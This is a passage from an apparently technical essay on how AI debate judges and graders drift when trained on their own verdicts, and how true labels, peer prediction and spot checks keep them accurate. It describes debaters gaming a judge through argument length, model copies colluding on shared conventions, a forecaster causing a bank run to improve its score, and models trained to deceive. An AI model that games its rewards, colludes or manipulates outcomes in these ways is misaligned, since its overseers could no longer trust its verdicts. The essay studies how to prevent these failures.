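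The judge then learns from the winning arguments. It can see how long an argument is but often can't tell why it won, so it attributes every win by a longer argument to length, even when the argument won because it was right. In the next round, it decides as many debates by length as the longer argument won in the previous round.

The debaters learn too, and one on the wrong side can always write a longer argument even though it can't make its answer right. Suppose the wrong side has the longer argument in 50 debates in round 1, 70 in round 2 and 90 in round 3.

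| Round | Debates the judge decides by length | Debates in which the wrong side wrote more | Wins for the longer argument | Wins for the right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 58 |
| 3 | 72 | 90 | 75 | 35 |

In round 2, for instance, the judge decides 60 of the 100 debates by length, so the longer argument wins all 60. It decides the other 40 correctly, and the longer argument wins 12 of them because the right side is longer in 30% of those debates. The right side wins all 40 of those debates and 18 of the 60 decided by length.

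The co-trained judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 35% in three rounds. A frozen judge that kept deciding 20 debates by length would have dropped only to 82%, because the wrong side would have won by writing more only in the debates that the judge couldn't follow. Without ground truth, the developers of the co-trained judge would see only that its verdicts had become more predictable, since length alone now predicts the winner in 75% of debates instead of 60%.

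If the side with the right answer also learns to write at length, it wins back some debates. Once the judge decides every debate by length and each side writes more half the time, accuracy settles at 50%. Debaters then have to write long arguments to keep up, and training the judge on who won does nothing to stop it from rewarding length.

The example exaggerates the judge's confusion. A judge that could detect correctness as easily as length would learn that length decided only 20 of the first 100 debates, and that number would stay at 20. A real judge is probably between these two, and closer to the example on questions where it can't assess the arguments. A length cap, like the one in the Google DeepMind experiment, would work here, but only because the developers know that length is the problem. They would have to discover separately any preference for confident wording or for whoever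 speaks first.

### The number-adding debate

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, found a similar problem in debates with a human judge. He began with the most natural policy for the judge, which is to rule honestly for whichever side seems more likely to be right. His test case was adding a list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time.

Suppose the list is 12, 9, 16, 13, 7, 11, 15 and 8, which add up to 91, and the first speaker falsely says 92. The second speaker answers that the first four numbers make 50 and the last four make 41. The judge can add 50 and 41, so the first speaker has to dispute one of the halves, for example by saying that the first four make 51. The second speaker answers that the first two of those make 21 and the other two make 29. The first speaker then has to dispute one of these pairs, which the judge can add without help. The false total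 is exposed after two splits, and a list a thousand times as long would need only about ten more.

The procedure fails if the first speaker doesn't reply. In an exchange that Demski imagined, the first speaker gives a total and refuses to say anything more. It argues that the first speaker usually tells the truth, because it can pick the right answer before the other speaker has to pick a different one. It adds that saying more would only give its opponent something to attack. The judge is persuaded, and the first speaker wins with a wrong answer.

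A judge who trusts the first speaker hardly responds even to a proven mistake. Suppose the judge thinks the first answer is right 95% of the time. The opponent then catches the speaker in a false statement, which happens in 60% of debates where the answer is wrong but also in 10% of debates where it is right, through harmless slips. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right becomes

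$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.6} = 0.76$$

An honest judge still rules for the first speaker, so that speaker has little reason to justify its claims or even avoid false ones.

Distrusting both debaters doesn't help either. Shown a correct breakdown of the sum, a distrustful judge can confirm that 12 + 9 = 21, 21 + 29 = 50 and 50 + 41 = 91. But the judge has no proof that the other pair makes 29 or that the last four numbers make 41, so the total could still be anything. Early in training the debaters' claims are unreliable, so the judge is right to distrust them, and debaters gain nothing by learning to split the sum.

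Demski also considered a rule that a debater loses if it is the first to make a claim that the judge, with the opponent's help, can recognize as false. The silent speaker doesn't lose under this rule either, because it has made only one claim and the judge can't check it.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, replied with a rule based on the debate's remaining length. With no time left, the judge makes a best guess. If there are $N+1$ steps left and nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of $N$ steps. If somebody does challenge it, the debate moves to the disputed claim. Under rules that OpenAI had used in its debate experiments, the judge then ignored the original question and ruled only on that claim. If one debater justifies its answer and the other neither justifies its own nor challenges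 its opponent's, the first debater should win.

Under these rules the silent speaker loses, because its opponent splits the sum and the speaker has to challenge a part or concede. Christiano accepted that the assumption about unchallenged claims is false early in training, arguing that dishonest justifications may succeed until opponents learn to challenge them. Even at the end of training, he wrote, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging, which is weaker than what the rule assumes.

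The exchange left several points open. Christiano said the basic open research question was how much a judge can infer about an answer from the fact that it survives a debate of a given length. He hoped that longer debates would justify stronger inferences. Demski said a description of OpenAI's rules cleared up some but not all of his confusion. He worried that debaters who know when a debate will end can make indefensible claims in the last step, and preferred a random ending. He was also concerned that a judge who knows which debater chose its answer first will favour that debater, and suggested hiding the order. His later essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes different payoffs and argues for debate without relying on factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into small parts.

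Another participant, Vanessa Kosoy, thought the judge should simply give an honest opinion and developers should supply more training data early on, such as human debates. She preferred yes-or-no questions with assigned sides, because a judge that gets used to good answers might start giving high scores without examining the arguments.

Christiano's rule resembles the checking equilibrium in the payoff table. The judge can rely on an unchallenged claim only if debaters challenge false ones, and debaters have a reason to challenge false claims only if the judge follows the rule. A person with written instructions can keep following the rule while the debaters learn what it rewards. A co-trained judge could move away from it during training, and if the judge learned only from its own verdicts, nothing in its training would show whether the unchallenged claims were true. Neither Demski nor Christiano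 discussed a judge of that kind.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A judge who expects the first speaker to be right can cause the first speaker to win. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar effect, in which a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts. In the paper, a forecast is a fixed point if it is accurate once it has been made, so that $f(p) = p$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $f(p)$ is the probability of the event after people have heard the forecast.

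Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they think a run is likely, and the probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

This has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The same bank, with the same finances, has a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper forecasts 10% and a 90% chance if it forecasts 90%, so either forecast would be accurate.

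Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast, observes how likely a run has become, and prints that number next. Starting from 0.5, its forecasts fall to 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and continue towards 0.1. Starting from 0.7, they rise towards 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable, since any forecast slightly above or below it moves away. The newspaper treats the current probability as given and does not try to influence it, much as stop-gradient treats a training target as a constant. Under suitable conditions this procedure leads to accurate forecasts, but an appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* notes that which fixed point it reaches depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure.

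A forecaster that takes its own influence into account has a preference among the fixed points. An honest forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at 0.6 but only 0.09 at 0.1 and at 0.9. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster prefers either extreme to the middle. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the fixed point with the best expected score never lies between others. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best strategy when forecasts have no influence. The two extremes here have the same expected Brier score, although one of them is a disaster for the bank.

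The forecaster can score even better with an inaccurate forecast. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the expected score improves to 0.054. No other forecast scores as well, so a forecaster trained to get the best score would cause a run and slightly overstate its probability. Oesterheld and colleagues found that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For events with two outcomes, they constructed scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close as desired to a fixed point, but these rules still favour some fixed points over others. For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can in general bring the best forecast that close to a fixed point.

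A judge that predicts its own verdict is an extreme case of self-fulfilling prediction, because $f(p) = p$ for every $p$. The Brier score then favours certainty, as it did for the judge that trained on debates it had decided. The bank's finances limit how much a forecast can affect the bank, but the truth about a debated question doesn't limit the judge's verdict at all.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example in which the incentive to score well leads to more deaths. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Certain patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts exactly 70%, they get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected Brier score is 0.13. If it predicts 71%, they get the care and only 20% die, but the expected score is 0.42, which is worse because lower Brier scores are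 better.

In Hudson's remedy, the hospital asks for separate predictions of what would happen with and without the care, and scores two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome would help all the predictors equally, so none would raise its score by doing so, and each would still have reason to predict accurately. Hudson proves that if the predictors know the true probabilities, the hospital can identify the action it prefers in any equilibrium. This works because whether a patient lives or dies can be checked independently of the predictions. Two judges that scored each other on their own verdicts would have no such outcome to measure against.

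### Paying people to agree with each other

John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. A sensible contestant picks the faces they expect others to pick, and the others reason the same way. A judge rewarded for agreeing with other verdicts is in a similar position.

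Economists have tried to design payments for agreement that make honesty worthwhile. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced peer prediction, a method for cases such as product reviews, where nobody can check a report against the truth. In an example from their 2004 draft, a product is equally likely to have high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with a high-quality product and 45% of the time with a low-quality one, so 65% of all experiences are good. A buyer who has had a bad experience should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If the site pays for plain agreement, this buyer does better by falsely reporting a good experience.

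Peer prediction instead rewards a buyer for giving information about what another buyer will report. The site uses the first buyer's report to estimate the probability of each possible report from a second buyer. When the second report arrives, the site pays the first buyer by applying a proper scoring rule to those probabilities. With the logarithmic rule, the buyer who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for lying. Honesty is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each buyer does best by being honest if the others are.

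But other equilibria exist. If all buyers report good experiences regardless of what happened, each scores −0.34, the logarithm of 0.71, which is the probability of a good report given another good report. A buyer who switched to a bad report would get −0.62. Lying together is therefore stable, and it scores higher than universal honesty, which averages −0.63. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) finds that the honest equilibrium typically doesn't have the highest expected payment. For questions with two possible answers, it adjusts the scoring rule and slightly modifies the method so that the honest equilibrium has a higher expected payment than any other.

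Other mechanisms change what counts as agreement. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method in which people give an answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted. If people predicted that 35% would answer "bad" and 46% do, "bad" scores well even though it is the minority answer.

Dasgupta and Ghosh published a mechanism in 2013 that uses several questions at once, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends it. In its simplest form, the mechanism pays two people for agreeing on the same question and subtracts their rate of agreement on different questions. The table applies this to the product example and adds a last row to show a weakness.

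| What both buyers report | Agreement on the same product | Agreement on different products | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their real experience | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.08 |
| "Good" every time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The opposite of their experience | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.08 |
| Whether the product has a long name, as half do | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Giving the same report every time now earns nothing, which would also discourage a judge from giving every debate the same verdict. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* proves for a more general mechanism that no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting and that uninformed reporting pays strictly less. The proof assumes that each person receives a single signal about each question. If both buyers can also see something irrelevant, such as the length of the name, they can agree about it perfectly and earn six times as much. For a debate judge,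 the length of an argument or the confidence of its wording could play the same role, because several readings of one transcript agree about length far more reliably than about a subtle error.

Reversed reports earn exactly as much as honest ones, and this problem is general. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved that every nontrivial mechanism that isn't given the probability of each signal in advance has equilibria in which people swap the labels and then report truthfully under the swapped labels. For each of these equilibria, there is some situation in which the payoff is at least as high as for honest reporting. Similarly, in contrast-consistent search, a probe that reverses every answer has the same loss as the original.

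Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a mechanism that pays individuals for agreement but lowers everyone's payment when reports agree too much overall. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, honesty then pays strictly more than any other except relabelled versions of honesty, which pay the same. They regard relabelling as unnatural and risky because it requires extreme coordination. This is a good argument about strangers reviewing products, but it is weaker for several verdicts from one judge, which come from the same parameters and would share a reversal or a preference for length without any communication.

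Researchers have recently applied peer prediction to language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question and then use a small "expert" model to predict one answer from another. The score of answer $A_s$ is

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

where $A_t$ is another model's answer and the probabilities come from the expert. If seeing $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.92. The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

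In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to give deceptive answers, then retrained with rewards for high peer prediction scores to undo the damage. Using an expert with only 135 million parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a conventional judge with 7 billion. In a separate test of telling honest answers from deceptive ones, conventional judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than 100 times, and it resisted deception better as the gap widened.

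These are strong results for a signal that uses no correct answers, but they depend on who takes part. In the training experiment, the scores came from four copies of the model, only one of which was told to deceive. An honest answer therefore usually helped the expert predict other honest answers. If most of the copies had given the same false answers, the scores would probably have favoured those.

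Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this condition when the groups are large and varied. Both results concern a single model deviating from honesty while the others stay honest, and the researchers name collusion among models as a problem for further research. If copies of one judge scored each other in this way, training would change them all together, so they could adopt a shared convention without any of them deviating alone.

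## How much outside evidence keeps a judge tied to the truth

No reward rule based only on verdicts reliably stops copies of one judge from settling on a shared mistake. But developers can usually work out the answers to some questions, with effort, and use the judge's own verdicts as labels for the rest. The number of true labels needed depends on how the judge's verdicts become labels and on how much a label on one question changes verdicts on others.

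### Mixed labels on a single question

Let $p$ be the probability the judge gives to a claim, and let $T$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. At each step the training label is $T$ with probability $e$, and otherwise the judge's own verdict. As in the earlier calculations, $p$ then moves a tenth of the way towards the label.

If the judge samples its verdict, the average label is $eT + (1-e)p$, and the expected change in $p$ is

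$$0.1\,\big(eT + (1-e)\,p - p\big) = 0.1\, e\,(T - p)$$

On average, the judge's own labels leave $p$ where it is, while the true labels move it towards the truth at each step by the learning rate times $e$ times the remaining distance. Any $e$ above zero is enough to shrink the average distance towards zero. At $e = 0.1$ the average distance shrinks by 1% a step and halves every 69 steps, and at $e = 0.01$ it halves about every 690. In a single run the judge can still become nearly certain of the wrong answer, but it can't stay there, because true labels keep arriving.

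The true labels don't have to be perfect. If they come from a person who makes random mistakes 10% of the time, the average for a true claim settles at 0.9. This agrees with Borkar's theorem on models that draw a fixed share of their samples from outside.

The result changes if the judge always names the side it finds more probable, which makes its verdicts hard labels. If the claim is true but $p$ is below one half, every verdict is 0, so the average label is $e$ and $p$ moves towards $e$. If $e$ is below one half, $p$ stays below one half and the verdict stays wrong. If $e$ is above one half, $p$ eventually rises past one half and the verdict changes, after which every label is correct.

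The table follows a judge that starts at 0.4 on a true claim with $e = 0.1$.

| Steps | Sampled verdicts, average over runs | Hard verdicts, average label at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

If labels arrive one at a time, the judge with hard verdicts could still recover by luck. Six true labels in a row would raise it from 0.10 to 0.52, but the chance that any given six labels are all true is one in a million. A developer could do better by giving each true label ten times the weight of a verdict, which would raise the true labels' share of the total weight from 10% to 53%, just over the threshold. Using the true labels first would require even fewer of them. Two would raise the judge from 0.4 to 0.514, and its own verdicts would then raise it the rest of the way.

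True labels at the start help only while the arguments stay the same. If the debaters later found a trick that pushed $p$ back below one half, training the judge on its own verdicts would make the error permanent.

### Labels on some questions, verdicts on others

The calculation above assumes that each question has its own supply of true labels, which is unrealistic. A developer either knows the answer to a question and can use it every time, or has no true labels for that question. On the unlabelled questions $e$ is zero, and the one-question model predicts that labels on other questions would change nothing. True labels on some questions can keep a judge accurate on the others only because the judge uses the same parameters for all of them.

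Measurements by Wilson and colleagues suggest that training on one question strongly influences the answers to others. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a small step along a question's own update changed its answer less than twice as much as a step along another question's update. They also examined 76 questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was wrong. They estimated that the combined update from majority labels still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of these questions, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

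That works when the errors are unrelated, and a judge's errors may not be. The judge described earlier favours long arguments, though length has no bearing on who is right. If it labels 100 debates by its majority verdict, all 100 labels reinforce the habit. If 20 debates chosen at random had true labels instead, about 10 of those labels would reinforce the habit and about 10 would weaken it, while the other 80 debates would still reinforce it. Even if the developer picked 20 debates that the longer side should lose, 80 labels would push towards length and 20 away from it. The judge would also learn from the true labels to use whatever evidence it can follow, so the outcome would be better than these counts suggest, but true labels on a random fifth of debates are still a weak defence against an error that the judge's verdicts share.

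*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a mixture on models that solve mathematics problems, with true labels for 20% of the problems and majority-vote labels for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of test problems for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Training labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
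| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true, chosen with knowledge of the answers | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true, chosen by a trained classifier | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

True labels on a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. Models trained only on that fifth did better than models trained on all the problems with majority labels on the rest, so the wrong majority labels hurt training more than the correct ones helped.

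Wang and colleagues got more from the same labelling budget by choosing which problems to label. They measured the gap between the rewards that a set of attempts would get under the true answer and under the majority answer. With 16 attempts, the gap is 0 when the majority is right, about 7 when eight attempts share a wrong answer and four are right, and never more than 8. Computing the gap requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it using small classifiers trained on the true labels already collected. CARE keeps the majority labels that look reliable, gets true labels for problems where the gap is probably large, and discards the rest. It uses the true labels both to train the model and to decide which of the model's own labels to trust. With true labels on 40% of the problems, CARE matched full labelling for the smallest model.

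For a judge with two possible verdicts, the gap can only be 0 or 8. It is 0 if the majority is right and 8 if the majority is wrong but at least one verdict is right. If all 16 verdicts are wrong, it is 0 again, because the true label gives them all the same reward and reinforcement learning has no difference in reward to learn from. Supervised learning can still teach the judge a verdict it never gives, because it moves the judge directly towards the label.

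Developers of reward models use similar mixtures. In *GRAM-R²* (2025), a reward model assigns pseudo-labels to a new batch of comparisons each round, then retrains on them together with its labelled data. The paper describes the spread of errors from noisy pseudo-labels as a main challenge.

### True labels first, then agreement alone

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the true labels at the start of training. It trains one model to solve science questions and to write checks for the solutions, such as "work backwards from the answer" or "test the physical units". Qwen3-235B, a fixed outside model with 235 billion parameters, applies every check to every solution and returns pass or fail.

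In the first stage, the model trains on questions with known answers, which make up 1 to 10% of the data in the paper (400 or 4,000 questions). A solution earns 1 if it is correct. A check that passes every correct solution earns the share of wrong solutions it rejects. A check that rejects any correct solution loses that share instead.

The second stage uses 18,000 or 30,000 questions without answers and scores solutions and checks against each other. A solution's reward is the share of checks it passes. When the system rewards the checks, it treats solutions that pass at least 80% of them as correct.

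He, Feng and colleagues explain that a check loses reward if it rejects even one solution that counts as correct, so the model can drift towards superficial checks that nearly everything passes, such as whether the solution has the right format. If every check accepts every solution, all solutions earn the same reward and the solver learns nothing. Their analysis simplifies the checker's reward to the pass rate, which would make an empty check, one that accepts everything, ideal. Under the actual rule an empty check earns zero, but it can still be the safer choice. If four solutions count as correct and a demanding check wrongly rejects each of them 16% of the time, it has an even chance of rejecting at least one, so its expected reward is also about zero. A check that rejects correct solutions more often than that does worse than an empty one.

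To prevent this, the second stage adds a reward for variety. A fixed language model converts each check into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system projects these onto a plane around their centre. If $\theta_j$ is the direction of check $j$ and there are $M$ checks, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j' \neq j}\big(1 - \cos(\theta_j - \theta_{j'})\big)$$

Checks that all point the same way earn 0, and four checks at right angles to each other earn 1.33 each. A second reward favours checks close to the centre, to discourage nonsense that earns credit only for being unusual. Both rewards discourage one kind of collapse, but they depend only on the text of the checks, so four useless checks on different themes would earn as much as four good ones.

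The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of science questions. Runs with labelled questions used 4,000 of them, and the second stage used 18,000 unlabelled questions.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 63.2% | 31.8% |
| Agreement stage only, no true labels | 58.1% | 63.0% | 31.6% |
| Labelled stage only | 62.6% | 63.3% | 32.0% |
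| Both stages, no variety or centre rewards | 63.1% | 63.3% | 32.1% |
| Both stages, with both rewards | 64.1% | 63.5% | 32.5% |

Training on agreement without true labels made the model slightly worse. After the labelled stage, it added almost nothing until He, Feng and colleagues included the two extra rewards. Without those rewards, the checks fell into a few dense clusters of simple tests, as they had predicted from their analysis. With 400 labelled questions instead of 4,000, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 62.1%, still above the starting point.

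These effects are small. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the full method answered five more correctly than the untrained model. Using 30,000 unlabelled questions raised its score to 65.7%, or three more correct answers. The model that graded the UGPhysics answers had also applied the checks during training, so some of the gain there may come from learning what that model accepts.

The model's skill at checking, which is closest to a judge's task, improved by at most one point on three tests. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, its score rose from 83.9% to 84.5% in the labelled stage and stayed there.

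The outside evaluator also matters because it keeps the second stage from depending entirely on the model's own judgments. It stays fixed during training and adds what it learned from its own training text. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 59.6% when the trained model applied its own checks instead. A fixed evaluator wasn't enough by itself, since accuracy fell to 58.1% when Qwen3-235B scored the solutions directly, without any checks. Sci-CoE shows that early labels and a frozen evaluator can support a long stretch of training on agreement, but not that early labels would be enough for a judge that decides everything itself. Debaters who search for a judge's weaknesses would also put more strain on those labels than science questions do.

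### Occasional checks on graders

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied a similar problem with people in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They asked how often a teacher must check the work of students who grade each other's essays. A student can make the effort to read an essay carefully, or glance at something superficial that everybody sees alike, such as its length. A teaching assistant grades a share of the essays, and the students' payment for grading those essays depends on whether they agree with the assistant. For the rest, the teacher can use peer prediction or pay everyone the same fixed amount.

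Gao and colleagues proved that peer prediction can raise the number of checks needed, even though it seems to provide extra evidence. Their result applies if, in a class where careful reading takes no effort and nobody checks the grades, all students reporting the superficial feature would be an equilibrium and would pay better than all of them grading honestly. Checks with fixed payments then never need to be more frequent than checks with peer prediction. Under mild assumptions, the condition holds for every applicable peer prediction method they knew of. Checks with fixed payments also give a stronger guarantee, since they make honest grading each student's best choice whatever the others do.

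Suppose that in their setting half the essays are good, the assistant is always right, and a careful student is right 80% of the time. The payment is the rate of agreement on the same essay minus the rate on different essays. When compared with the assistant, a careful student earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, and one who reports whether the essay is long earns 0. If careful reading costs 0.03, checking 10% of the essays is enough to cover that cost.

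Now suppose the students are also paid for agreeing with each other on the unchecked essays. Two careful students agree 68% of the time and earn 0.18 each, while two who report length always agree and earn 0.5. If the teacher checks a share $c$ of the essays, honest grading by everyone pays at least as well as reporting length only if

$$0.3c + 0.18(1-c) - 0.03 \;\geq\; 0.5(1-c)$$

which requires $c$ to be at least 56%. Persuading one student to give up the length habit while the others keep it would take checks on 66%.

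Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that the theorem depends on restrictive assumptions. It fixes the size of the payments, although a teacher could check fewer essays and pay more for each. It adds up payments essay by essay, although paying graders by rank usually motivates them better. It also assumes that careless graders all see the same superficial signal. In simulations with payment by rank, where careless graders produced unrelated random noise, they found that some peer prediction methods motivated graders about as well as checking half of the tasks or more. They still regard shared signals that take little effort to observe as potentially a very strong criticism, because people who label AI answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds more easily than whether it is true.

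A judge's repeated verdicts fit the assumptions of Gao and colleagues more closely, since they come from the same parameters and probably rely on the same shortcuts. Paying a fixed amount for unchecked essays corresponds to leaving unlabelled questions out of training, which worked better for Wang and colleagues than adding majority labels. Paying more for each check corresponds to giving true labels extra weight, which let the judge with hard verdicts recover.

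In a later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) propose letting the students' reports influence which essays to check. Developers training a judge might check debates where its verdicts fit a suspected shortcut, such as always siding with the longer argument. Checking only debates where it disagrees with itself would miss that habit.

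### Ties that slow drift

Developers who can't get many true labels often try to keep the model from drifting in other ways. Such a measure gives the judge information about the truth only if its effect would differ if the truth were different. The table shows the final probability that a judge in the one-question model gives a claim after starting at 0.4. The penalty pulls the judge towards its starting probability with a weight of 0.1. The slow copy is a version of the judge that follows it with a delay and supplies the labels.

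| Tie | Sampled verdicts, claim true | Sampled verdicts, claim false | Hard verdicts, claim true | Hard verdicts, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for leaving the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Labels from a slow copy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% true labels | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The figures for sampled verdicts are long-run averages. Only true labels give different results for a true claim and a false one.

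The judge's pretrained starting point, here 0.4, carries information. If the pretraining text settles the claim, the judge starts higher when the claim is true. But the judge gets this information only once, before the game begins, and can lose it in later training. For example, the mathematics-trained models of Rahman and colleagues improved under majority voting but collapsed under a reward for confidence.

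A penalty for moving away from the start preserves that information but adds none. With sampled verdicts, the penalty has the same form as the pull of true labels, with the judge's original opinion in place of the truth. It stops single runs from becoming certain for no reason, which helps if the original judge was good. With hard verdicts, a judge that started on the wrong side stays wrong and is only slightly less certain. A strong penalty would also limit what a judge learns from true labels.

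Slowly updated copies delay the effect of a wrong verdict on the labels, which gives unrelated errors time to average out. Liang and colleagues got a similar effect by combining remembered verdicts with current ones to make labels for their judge. Neither slowly updated copies nor stop-gradient changes which final states are possible. The copy still has to be updated, though. When Zhang and colleagues never updated it, the accuracy of its labels stayed around 25%, while the labels from an updated copy grew steadily more accurate. The improvement came from the model being trained, and a copy gains it only through updates from that model.

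A jury of different judges can contain information that one judge lacks, because its members may have learned different things. How much a larger jury helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. He, Feng and colleagues give a formula for their checks that applies equally to jurors. If each of $M$ jurors is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of their average verdict is

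$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{M}\,\big[1 + (M-1)\rho\big]$$

With 16 jurors who are each wrong 30% of the time, the standard deviation of their average vote is 0.11 if their errors are uncorrelated and 0.33 if the correlation between any two jurors' errors is 0.5. For a single juror, it is 0.46.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of three to seven judges on debates. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human juries from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No form of jury significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges. The study did not train these juries. If jurors trained on each other's verdicts, their errors would probably become more alike, and the jury would gradually lose the variety that made it useful. Noticing this would still require checking some verdicts against known answers, because the jurors would agree whether they were all right or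 all shared the same error.
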